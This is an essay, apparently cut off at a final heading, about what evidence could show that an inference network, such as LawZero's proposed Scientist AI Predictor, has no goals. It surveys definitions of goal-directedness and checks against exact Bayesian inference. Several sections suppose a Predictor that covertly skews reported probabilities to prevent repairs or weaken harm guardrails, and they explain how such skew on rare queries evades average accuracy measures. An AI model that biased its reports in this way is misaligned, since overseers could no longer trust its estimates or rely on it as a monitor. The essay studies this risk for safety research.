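# What evidence could establish that a trained inference network has no goals

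## What is an inference network, and why suspect it of having goals?

An inference network is a neural network trained to estimate how probable a statement is, given some evidence. In one pass, it outputs a number close to the probability that Bayesian reasoning would give the statement. Such networks matter to AI safety because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, propose building powerful AI around one. They argue that it would predict what happens without preferring any outcome. The mathematics behind the proposal describes an ideal network. Whether a particular trained network is also indifferent to outcomes is an empirical question, and it is not obvious what evidence could settle it.

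### Bayes' rule and a faulty machine

Bayesian reasoning begins with a prior, the probability of a statement before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, and it has a counterpart for the case where the statement is false. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of the statement once the evidence is known:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm)

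Take a machine that has a fault with probability 0.1. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and with probability 0.2 if there is none. A thousand such machines would on average divide up like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 machines whose alarm sounds, 90 have a fault, so the exact posterior after an alarm is 1/3. After silence it is 10/730, or about 0.014. The figure after an alarm is much lower than many people expect because faults are rare and false alarms outnumber true ones two to one.

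The operator orders a repair whenever the reported probability of a fault exceeds 0.25. The operator will therefore order a repair if the alarm sounds and not otherwise, provided that the person or system reporting the probability does so correctly.

### Why anyone would train a network to do this

The only part of Bayes' rule that is hard to compute is the denominator, P(alarm). It is the probability of the alarm summed over every way it could have come about, which here means with a fault and without one. For a machine with 30 parts, each either working or broken, the sum has over a billion terms. With 300 parts, it has about 2 × 10^90. Some problems have a structure that lets an algorithm skip most of the sum, but most open-ended questions about the world do not. Exact inference on them is intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing would finish it.

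Random sampling can approximate each answer, but the computation must be repeated for every question. Amortized inference moves most of that computation to training. For the simple machine, a program would draw fault or no fault at random from the prior, then alarm or silence from the corresponding likelihood. The network's input is whether the alarm sounded, and its output is a probability q that there is a fault. The program then computes a penalty, −ln q if there was a fault and −ln(1 − q) if there was not, and adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the network can answer any new query at once.

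The penalty does the work. Among cases with an alarm, one in three has a fault, so the average penalty is

−(1/3) ln q − (2/3) ln(1 − q)

and this is smallest at exactly q = 1/3. A network that drives its average penalty as low as possible therefore ends up reporting the posterior, although nobody told it the posterior or wrote Bayes' rule into it.

Some error remains when the network and its training are limited. Anyone can measure this error on the toy machine, because the exact answer is available. But people would want an inference network for other questions because the exact answer usually isn't available, and then they can't measure the error this way.

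### The Scientist AI

LawZero calls its design the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of its current form. The design is still under development. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, which people write to persuade, please, sell and deceive. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that a network trained this way also learns how people pursue their aims through language, and learns to repeat claims whether or not they are true. To address this, the proposed design starts with contextualization, which means rewriting the training data to keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X". For example, the false statement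 that the Sun revolves around the Earth is replaced by the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. Bengio and colleagues reserve plain factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a given source said a given thing at a given time. The truth of the claim itself becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer.

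How well this would work at scale is an open question. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but not a finished algorithm, and the boundary between factual statements and communication acts differs slightly between accounts. LawZero's plain-language post, *The Case for Scientist AI*, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the technical paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts.

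The Predictor, the central inference network, takes a statement, with or without context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Given LawZero's example, "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but for which words come next. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries and can output only a number.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a query, as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture. The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and how probable the answer would be if that statement were true, and the system takes a weighted average. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether current language models have this kind of consistency, identifies agreement between the direct answer and this average with the law of total probability.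 On the toy machine, the query might be "the alarm will sound" and the Explainer's proposal "there is a fault". The average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, so the direct answer should also be 0.27.

The last component is the guardrail, which can withhold an answer. Before releasing a prediction, the surrounding software estimates the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold, the user receives "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance of success, but the guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance of harm from releasing that figure and withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 percent, the increase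 in log-odds would be about 3.7.

### Why the Predictor has to want nothing

The Predictor also serves as the guardrail, by answering a question about harm. The same network therefore answers the user's question, evaluates the Explainer's proposals and, in effect, determines whether its own answer is safe to release. The rest of the design can be untrustworthy only because the Predictor is supposed to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues say explicitly that the component that generates ideas may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, so long as the component that assigns probabilities evaluates them neutrally. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

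In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio also suggests using such systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs to or outputs from untrusted AI agents. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise describes the Predictor as a supervisory model that forecasts the consequences of actions an agent proposes, such as deploying a software patch.

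A Predictor with a preference about outcomes would undermine all of this. Without issuing any commands, it could put the probability of harm slightly too low in the cases that mattered to it, and the software around it would act on that estimate. The repair rule works the same way as the guardrail, by comparing a number with a threshold to determine whether something happens in the world.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if the prior, the class of models and the data determine its answers, and no preference about the effects of an answer plays any part. An honest Predictor can still make mistakes because its data were poor or it had too little computing power. More data and computing power help with these mistakes, but they would not obviously help with a Predictor that gave wrong answers because it preferred their effects.

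### Where the suspicion comes from

LawZero has reasons for optimism. A network with random initial weights has no coherent goals, and neither does the posterior it is trained towards. The training is also meant to be consequence-invariant, which roughly means that no part of it rewards or penalizes the network for the consequences of its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues think the difficulty is making sure that the network does not happen to acquire goals as optimization moves it from its random start towards the posterior.

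An inference network could end up with goals because training selects for outputs. The penalty in the alarm example depends only on q and on whether there was a fault, so two networks that report the same q get the same penalty, however differently they arrived at it. After an alarm, a network might arrive at 1/3 by in effect storing two numbers and looking up the right one. It might instead have learned something equivalent to Bayes' rule and carry out the arithmetic. Or it might score candidate reports (0.01, 0.02 and so on) against some criterion encoded in its weights and output the best scorer.

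The network that scores candidates is an inner optimizer, meaning a trained network, or part of one, that searches for outputs that do well on an objective it represents. If the objective is expected accuracy, its answers match the others' up to rounding. But the penalty doesn't require that objective. "Expected accuracy, plus a bonus for avoiding repairs on machines of type K" would do equally well in training if machines of type K never came up there. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, raised the worry that an inner optimizer might generalize in goal-directed ways that the training objective never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues cite the paper when they raise the same worry about their own design.

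Even when the relevant cases come up in training, the pressure against a useful false report can be weak. To prevent the repair after an alarm, a network only has to report 0.24 where the truth is 1/3, which raises its average penalty in alarm cases from 0.637 to 0.659. Forcing a repair after silence, by reporting 0.26 where the truth is 0.014, would add about eleven times as much to the penalty. On the toy problem, enough training would remove even the small distortion. But in a network that answers questions on every subject and gets many of them slightly wrong, an error of that size on a narrow class of queries might not stand out.

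Suspecting the toy machine of having goals is absurd, because two stored numbers are enough for its task and nothing in training favors a more elaborate solution. The case is less clear for a network that must answer questions whose exact answers nobody can compute. It cannot store all the answers, and searching among possible explanations is a natural way to do inference, so it may search internally just to answer the questions. A good Predictor must also forecast what people and other AI systems will do, which means modelling planning and deception. The network may well contain the components of an optimizer, therefore, without having any preference of its own.

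Bengio and colleagues reply that sustained harm would take many coordinated errors, that networks with such a pattern are rare among networks of similar accuracy, and that the training they propose gives no signal that would select for them. Their theorem tries to make this argument precise. They also concede that an inner optimizer in the weights might give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, and that beliefs the network cannot put into words might never surface through the Explainer. The case for suspecting goals is weaker than it can sound, because it establishes only that a network with the right outputs could have reached them by a route nobody specified, not how often this happens.

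### Would it care about the repair?

Suppose a trained network reports 1/3 after an alarm and 0.014 after silence. The fault is either present or absent before the network reports anything, so the report cannot make itself true. In LawZero's example of the opposite case, a footballer predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The repair comes after the report and has no bearing on the right answer, so something has gone wrong if the prospect of a repair changes the number at all.

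Both reports are exactly right, and a network with no interest in repairs would give them. A network that favoured repairing every machine whose alarm sounds would give them too, because the correct probability, 1/3, is already above the threshold for repair. A network that disfavoured repairs would have had to report 0.25 or less after the alarm to prevent one. This network didn't, at least for this machine, with the question in this form, and while somebody was checking. Showing that it doesn't care whether the repair happens would take more evidence.

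## What does the claim "it has no goals" assert?

In one sense, every system has a goal, because its behavior maximizes some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. The alarm network maximizes the function that gives 1 if it reports 1/3 after an alarm and 0.014 after silence, and 0 if it reports anything else. A brick maximizes the function that rewards behaving like a brick. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about bricks and bottle caps, and adds that it is neither interesting nor useful to know.

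If "it has no goals" means that no utility function fits the network's behavior, the claim is always false, because some utility function fits any behavior. This is the triviality problem. Restricting the claim to interesting utility functions leaves it empty until somebody says which ones are interesting. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to avoid the problem. An investigator can define the utility function only over things other than the system's own outputs, such as whether the repair happens. Or the investigator can penalize complicated functions, so that one which merely lists the system's behavior gains nothing over the list.

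The claim "it has no goals" is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as having a goal, and people have done this differently. Some ask how best to predict the system, some ask whether it would respond to a change in the effects of its outputs, and some ask what computation it carries out. Others treat goal-directedness as a quantity. A network can therefore have goals in one of these senses but not in another.

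### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance works well for animals but badly for stones. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already explain.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. Each kind of description gives the observed behavior some probability. If both kinds are equally plausible beforehand, then

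P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the candidate agents, averaged by their prior weights, give to the behavior, and D is the same for the candidate devices.

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The candidate devices were reflexes, which choose the next move from the last move and whatever is directly ahead. The candidate agents headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favored a device by more than two hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favored an agent by about 940 to one. Even a 66-step route to a balloon only 36 steps away favored an agent by nearly 100,000 to one.

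On this behavioral reading, "it has no goals" means that treating the system as an agent predicts its behavior no better than treating it as a device. But a failed search for goals is evidence only against the goals the investigator tried. On one path, for example, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. Models of an agent with a fixed goal predicted this path much worse than models of reflexes did, while models of an agent that could switch goals predicted it much better.

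An inference network can also be described either as a device that reports the posterior or as an agent that wants to report accurately, and the two descriptions predict exactly the same numbers. Orseau and colleagues say that the thermostat is a similarly close case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. I don't know of any way to choose between such descriptions from behavior alone, and it probably doesn't matter, since nobody is worried about a desire for accuracy on a question whose answer is already fixed. The claim worth testing is that no goal about repairs, or about anything else the answers affect, predicts the network's behavior better than describing it as an honest reporter does.

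### If the operator reversed the rule

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will go left.

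The same method can distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Now suppose the operator reverses the repair rule and repairs only the machines with a reported probability below 0.25. This doesn't affect whether a machine has a fault, so a network with no goal involving repairs should give the same answers. A network that has the goal of causing repairs, and has information about the new rule, would report lower numbers. On the causal reading, the claim is false if an answer changes when only its effects have changed. This test needs an exception for questions whose correct answer depends on the repair, such as whether the machine will be running tomorrow, because those answers should change with the rule.

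Requiring that the network have information about the new rule makes the claim easy to satisfy. A thermostat would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They also exclude most policies produced by reinforcement learning, once training has stopped and the weights are frozen. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, and the policy together with its training process, because the designers or the training would have produced something else if the world had worked differently.

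The alarm network's only input is whether the alarm sounded, so it cannot detect a change in the repair rule and passes the causal test automatically. It would pass even if training it to prevent repairs had led it to report 0.24 after every alarm. The causal claim is more informative for a network whose input can describe how people will use the answer, since even frozen weights can respond to a description. The claim can also be applied to the training process, where it concerns whether different effects would have led to a different network. LawZero's consequence-invariance requirement applies to training, so a network trained under it could still respond to descriptions of use if it had picked up a preference by accident.

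### Searching for an answer and wanting an outcome

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network an inner optimizer if it internally searches for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. On this mechanistic reading, finding such a search and its objective inside the network would refute the claim that it has no goals.

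Taken literally, this would rule out a lot of harmless inference. For example, to estimate the probability of a fault in the machine with 30 parts, a network might generate combinations of broken parts, score each by how well it explains the alarm, and keep the best ones. This is a search guided by a represented objective. But the objective concerns the state the machine is already in, and the search ends when the network answers.

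A network with a preference about the world would score candidate answers partly by their effects, such as whether they lead to a repair. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. The preference would have to be in the weights, and the network would apply it to each query separately. Its errors across queries would still tend toward answers that lead to a repair. The mechanistic claim is more useful if it denies only objectives of this kind and allows search for the answer to a single query.

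Even then, it doesn't rule out everything people worry about. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals. A network could have memorized "report 0.24 for machines of type K" and prevent those repairs without searching for anything, and the result would be the same for the operator.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the further problem that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that looks for something yellow will find cheese if the yellow things around it are cheese, but nobody inspecting the mouse would find a representation of cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that goals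 have no distinctive signature in the weights. One experiment with raw weights seems weak support for this conclusion, and they acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. Still, the result is a fair warning that very different weights can serve the same goal.

### Goal-directedness as a quantity

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision with n options, the formula is

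MEG = max over π′ of E[ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here d is the option the system takes, s is what it observes, and E averages over the system's actual behavior. Each π′ is the behavior of a hypothetical agent pursuing U. These agents range from hopeless to perfect, and each is as random as its level of success allows. When the system makes several decisions, the formula sums the terms for each one.

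A mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The hypothetical agent that fits it best does the same, and gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

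The alarm network can have a score too. Let its decision be whether to report more than 0.25, and let U be 1 if a repair follows and 0 if not. An agent that cares only about repairs has no use for the alarm, so each hypothetical agent reports more than 0.25 with some fixed probability. The correct network does so 27 percent of the time, and the best-fitting agent matches this. The score is

0.27 ln 0.27 + 0.73 ln 0.73 + ln 2 ≈ 0.11

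A network that always reports less than 0.25 to prevent every repair scores 0.69. The measure distinguishes it from the correct network, but the correct network doesn't score zero either. It looks slightly averse to repairs because most machines stay silent. And if U rewards repairing the machines whose alarm sounded and leaving the rest alone, the correct network scores the full 0.69, since it does what an agent with that goal would do. Anyone making a graded claim about an inference network should therefore compare its score with an honest reporter's score on the same questions, rather than with zero.

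The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In a grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to four and tested the optimal policy each time. Its score for reaching the region fell as the region grew, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. For the same reason, a preference for repairs that would happen anyway produces only a low score.

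If nobody knows which goal to test, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one that fits best. With a flexible class, such as functions a neural network computes, the search may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on goal-directedness. That bound can refute the claim that goal-directedness is below some level, but can't establish it. The measure can also miss a goal about something nobody thought to measure, and the system's score can change in new situations.

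### Three pillars and a weighted classifier

Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero's account of agency rests on three pillars: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence (learning, memory and reasoning). Each is a matter of degree, and a system is agentic to the extent that it has a lot of all three. The Scientist AI is supposed to combine high intelligence with few affordances and very little goal-directedness.

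The Predictor can only output a number, but software, such as the repair rule, acts on that number. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on the Predictor having no goals.

Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. On their account, a classifier trained with log likelihood, the penalty from the alarm example, is not goal-directed, while one that puts double weight on one class does have a preference. The alarm network can test this. If the penalty is twice as large whenever there was a fault, the average penalty after an alarm becomes

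−(2/3) ln q − (2/3) ln(1 − q)

and the best report rises from 1/3 to 1/2. After silence, it rises from 0.014 to 0.027. These changes don't affect any repairs on this machine, but across other machines the operator would now repair those whose true probability of a fault lies between 1/7 and 1/4. The weighted penalty treats a missed fault as worse than a false alarm, and the reports lean accordingly.

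It is less clear that the network has the preference. If the operator reversed the repair rule, the network would still report 1/2, even though that report would now prevent the repair. Ordinary log-likelihood training would also produce the same reports if the training data had twice the odds of a fault, 2 to 9 instead of 1 to 9. So the same network could come from the method that supposedly gives it a preference or from the method that supposedly doesn't.

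The example works better as a description of training objectives. The unweighted penalty is smallest at the posterior, so enough training removes a bias. Weighting the penalty moves the minimum away from the posterior, so enough training creates a bias. The weights reflect a preference about errors held by the person who chose them, but we can't tell from either objective whether the network has a preference of its own.

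### Four systems

The readings give different results even for familiar systems, such as a chess engine that searches through moves and a weather model that includes the step for setting its starting conditions.

| | Behavioral: does an agent description predict better? | Causal: would outputs change if their effects did? | Mechanistic: does it search over an objective? | Graded: how goal-directed is it? |
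|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About equally well | No, unless its designers count as part of it | No | Maximal towards the set temperature |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, if it receives the new rules | Yes | High towards winning |
| Weather model | No | No | Yes, to fit its starting state to observations | Zero towards the weather |
| Alarm network | No, but "wants accuracy" ties | No, since it has no information about them | Outputs alone can't show this | 0.11 towards fewer repairs |

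The chess engine has a goal on every reading, but the goal is only about positions on a board, and few people consider it dangerous. Many weather forecasting centers search for the state of the atmosphere that best fits recent observations. This makes their systems optimizers on the mechanistic reading, though nobody thinks they want any particular weather. The weather model's score towards the weather is zero because a forecast has no effect on the weather. Its score towards umbrella sales could be higher, since forecasts do affect those.

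### From weak claims to strong ones

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure reflects the fit between a system and the investigator's model of it. Part of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Similarly, a network might favor fewer repairs, fewer repairs to machines of type K, or lower maintenance costs, and a test for one could miss another.

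An investigator has to choose the inputs, the goals and the size of effect to test for, but can state these choices as part of the claim. Whether the network's answers favor those goals by that much on those inputs is then a factual question. The size of effect should be specified in outcomes as well as probabilities, because lowering a reported probability from 0.26 to 0.24 prevents a repair, while lowering one from 0.9 to 0.7 doesn't affect whether the repair happens.

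With the scope included, the claim comes in several strengths, here from weakest to strongest:

1. On a fixed set of test questions, the network's errors do not favor one named outcome, such as fewer repairs, by more than a stated amount.
2. On those questions, its errors do not favor any outcome on a stated list, and its answers do not move when only the description of their use changes.
3. The same is true of the questions that the network will meet in use, including questions about unfamiliar machines and questions that nobody checks.
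4. On all those questions, the same is true of every goal about the effects of answers, listed or not, and small errors do not add up to a large effect.
5. The network has no such leaning, however small, on any possible input.

Testing can support claims 1 and 2 directly. To support claims 3 and 4, we need some reason to think that untested questions resemble tested ones, which knowledge of the network's internal workings might provide. No finite set of tests could establish claim 5.

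LawZero's theorem does not exactly match any claim on this list. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it would cause a specified harm with a probability above a set threshold, and they argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Like claim 3, the theorem covers the Predictor's use as a whole, but a Predictor with a strong preference for something harmless would not count as dangerous under this definition. The theorem also concerns what training tends to produce, so it leaves open whether a particular network is an exception. It covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, so it does not apply when one low report is enough to prevent a repair.

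## What does agreement with exact inference on small problems show?

An inference network's reports can be compared with the exact posterior on the alarm network and on some larger problems, where the inference network has to do more than store two numbers. If the reports equal the posterior on some set of questions, no preference, including any that nobody thought of, is distorting them there. This makes the comparison a stronger test than one for any single goal. It is harder to say what agreement implies about questions outside the set.

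### Measuring the gap

The experimenter chooses a prior and a likelihood for which exact computation is feasible, simulates data and computes the posterior. The network receives the same data, and the experimenter measures how far its answer is from the exact one. The experimenter repeats this over many random problems, preferably ones not used in training.

There are two common measures of the gap. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the network's distribution Q from the exact distribution P is

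KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

and it is zero only if the two are identical. If the alarm network reports 0.24 after an alarm instead of 1/3, the total variation is 0.093 and the KL divergence is 0.022 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is also what the false report adds to the average training penalty after an alarm.

A low average divergence can hide serious errors on a rare type of machine. Suppose the network gives the false report only for type K machines, which are one in a hundred. Alarms sound on 27 percent of machines, so the average divergence over all machines is 0.27 × 0.01 × 0.022, or about 0.00006 nats. That looks almost perfect, yet the false reports have prevented every repair that type K machines should have had. An average is therefore much more informative when reported with the worst errors and a breakdown by type of question.

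### Causal graphs on five nodes

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) compared a network with an exact posterior over causal graphs. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object in steps and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior without computing the denominator in Bayes' rule.

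The objects were directed acyclic graphs, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on others and never form a loop. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs, few enough for a program to score them all. Deleu and colleagues generated 20 true graphs, simulated 100 data points from each, and compared the exact and estimated probabilities of features such as an arrow or a path from one variable to another. The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated.

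Correlation is weaker than agreement. A network that multiplied every probability by 0.72 would report 0.24 instead of 1/3 and still correlate perfectly with exact inference. This error would be visible in the paper's scatter plots but not in the correlation coefficient. Errors in the probabilities of whole graphs can also cancel out in the probabilities of single arrows and paths.

With 20 variables there are more than 10^72 graphs, too many to compute the exact posterior, so Deleu and colleagues had to use other measures, such as how much the sampled graphs differed from the true one. These don't measure how closely the network matches the exact posterior, because even the exact posterior gives some probability to wrong graphs.

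Substitutes like these can be badly misleading. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular accuracy measure that compares the average score of a network's samples with the average score under the target distribution, capped at 100 percent. Two kinds of GFlowNet that provably sample from the wrong distribution got 100 percent on every task where they were tried. A GFlowNet that had learned the target accurately got between 81 and 97 percent. The wrong ones did better because they drew too many high-scoring objects, which the capped measure doesn't penalize.

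### Wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks where the exact posterior is computable and there are far too many possible problems for a network to memorize. The networks were small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with about 2.7 million parameters in the two main tasks.

In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The right answer gives equal probability to every unused output. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings. On 2,000 new ones, the entropy of the transformer's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, was off by 0.003 bits on average. A network of similar size without attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier input,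 was off by 1.85 bits.

Another task used hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and produces visible symbols. The best transformer's entropy was off by 0.000075 bits. A second transformer of nearly the same size, trained for a comparison of architectures, was off by 0.049 bits, about 650 times as much. A good result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even a very similar one. In a third task, linear regression with Gaussian noise, the transformer's divergence from the exact prediction was 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for the network without attention.

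Entropy can miss a preference, because probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 have the same entropy. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that matching entropy isn't enough in general, so they also report divergences: 0.00082 nats for new inputs in the pairing task and 0.00011 for the hidden Markov models. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the total variation of 0.018 they give beside it. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.00011 nats implies an average total variation of at most about 0.007, so one of the two reported figures is either wrong or averaged differently. Even if the divergence is correct, it is nearly twice what preventing every repair on type K would cause.

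Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, also made the network infer what kind of rule it was facing. In their first experiment, the rule either shifted 16 numbers by the same amount, wrapping around at the end, or paired them arbitrarily. Three observations that fit a shift raise the exact probability of a shift from 0.5 to 0.995. When the input used ordinary number tokens, the network's entropy was off by 0.12 bits. When it used symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next, with a header giving their order, the entropy was off by 1.28 bits and the network's implied probability of a shift was off by 0.92. Making the network 112 times as large did not fix this.

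Exact inference gives equivalent answers in either notation. A tester who used only number tokens would have concluded that the network could choose between kinds of rule, but that conclusion would have been wrong for the same problem in the other notation.

Prior-data fitted networks, which are practical systems, also learn from synthetic problems drawn from a prior. Dalal and colleagues say that work on them evaluates predictive accuracy, whereas a wind tunnel compares the network's probabilities with the exact ones. The difference matters for the alarm network because "no fault" is the best guess whether the fault probability is 0.24 or 1/3, but only 1/3 leads to a repair.

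### Checks that need less than the whole posterior

Simulation-based calibration, introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), needs only samples from the approximate posterior. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and uses the network to sample possible values given those data. The tester then records the true value's rank among these samples. If inference is exact, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven histogram of ranks over many repetitions reveals an error.

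The method relies on the identity that the posterior, averaged over the data, equals the prior, as *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) states. For the alarm network, 0.27 × 1/3 + 0.73 × 0.014 comes to about 0.1, which matches the prior.

But a network that ignored the alarm and reported 0.1 for every machine would also satisfy the identity and pass the rank test. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantities to rank affects what the check can detect. Here, looking separately at machines whose alarm sounded would reveal the error, because a third of them have faults and the network would report 0.1.

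The method can also miss a distortion confined to rare machines. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, and such a distortion hardly changes that average. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to test whether inference works given the data actually observed. One of their examples is a neuroscience model that uses a neural network for amortized inference. Both versions of the method need a program that simulates the problem. Such a program is easy to write for the alarm, but nobody has one for the Predictor's questions about the world at large.

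da Silva and colleagues found a way to make some exact comparisons without the full posterior. The denominator in Bayes' rule cancels when one divides the probability of one explanation by that of another. After an alarm, for example, the odds of a fault are 0.09 to 0.18, whatever P(alarm) is. Their test picks small random sets of objects, rescales the network's probabilities and the exact scores to sum to one within each set, and averages the total variation between them. In two tasks where they could also compute the true error, its rank correlation with their measure was 0.99 and 0.90, and their measure was up to a thousand times faster.

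For a machine with 300 parts, this could show whether a network correctly compares the probabilities of two combinations of broken parts. It would not directly check the probability that a given part is broken, which is a sum over an enormous number of combinations. The Predictor's answers are mostly sums of this kind.

### Errors that need no goal

A mismatch with the exact posterior is weak evidence that a network has a goal, because networks get posteriors wrong for many other reasons. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested several methods that scientists use to infer causes from simulations. All could produce overconfident posteriors, meaning ranges that contain the true value less often than stated. Combining several networks helped. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) considers overconfidence much worse than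 underconfidence in science, where the aim is to rule out false hypotheses and an overly narrow posterior may rule out the true one. None of this is a reason to think the methods prefer one scientific result to another.

Some errors come from what a network cannot represent. da Silva and colleagues gave a GFlowNet a choice between two graphs whose correct probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9. The kind of network they used could not distinguish the steps leading to the two graphs, so it gave each a probability of 0.5 throughout training.

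Amortized inference adds its own error, called the amortization gap, which is the accuracy a network loses by using the same weights for every query instead of being fitted to each one. Suppose that alarms come equally often from two types of machine, whose exact fault probabilities after an alarm are 1/3 and 1/5. If a small network effectively has to use one number for both, its average penalty is lowest at 4/15, or about 0.267. The operator's threshold for repair is 0.25, so the operator repairs both types, even though the second type's exact probability is below the threshold. Sharing weights is enough to cause this error, which could be mistaken for a preference for repairs.

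One way to estimate the gap is to spend more computation on a single query and see how much the answer improves. In the Scientist AI, this could mean comparing the Predictor's one-pass answers with those from the Explainer's longer route. Bengio and colleagues describe the one-pass answers as fast but potentially incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar questions, and the longer route is meant to improve them. An error that disappears on the longer route probably came from limited computation. An error that remains is harder to interpret, because the Predictor also assigns the probabilities on that route and could repeat the same distortion.

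### Where exact answers run out

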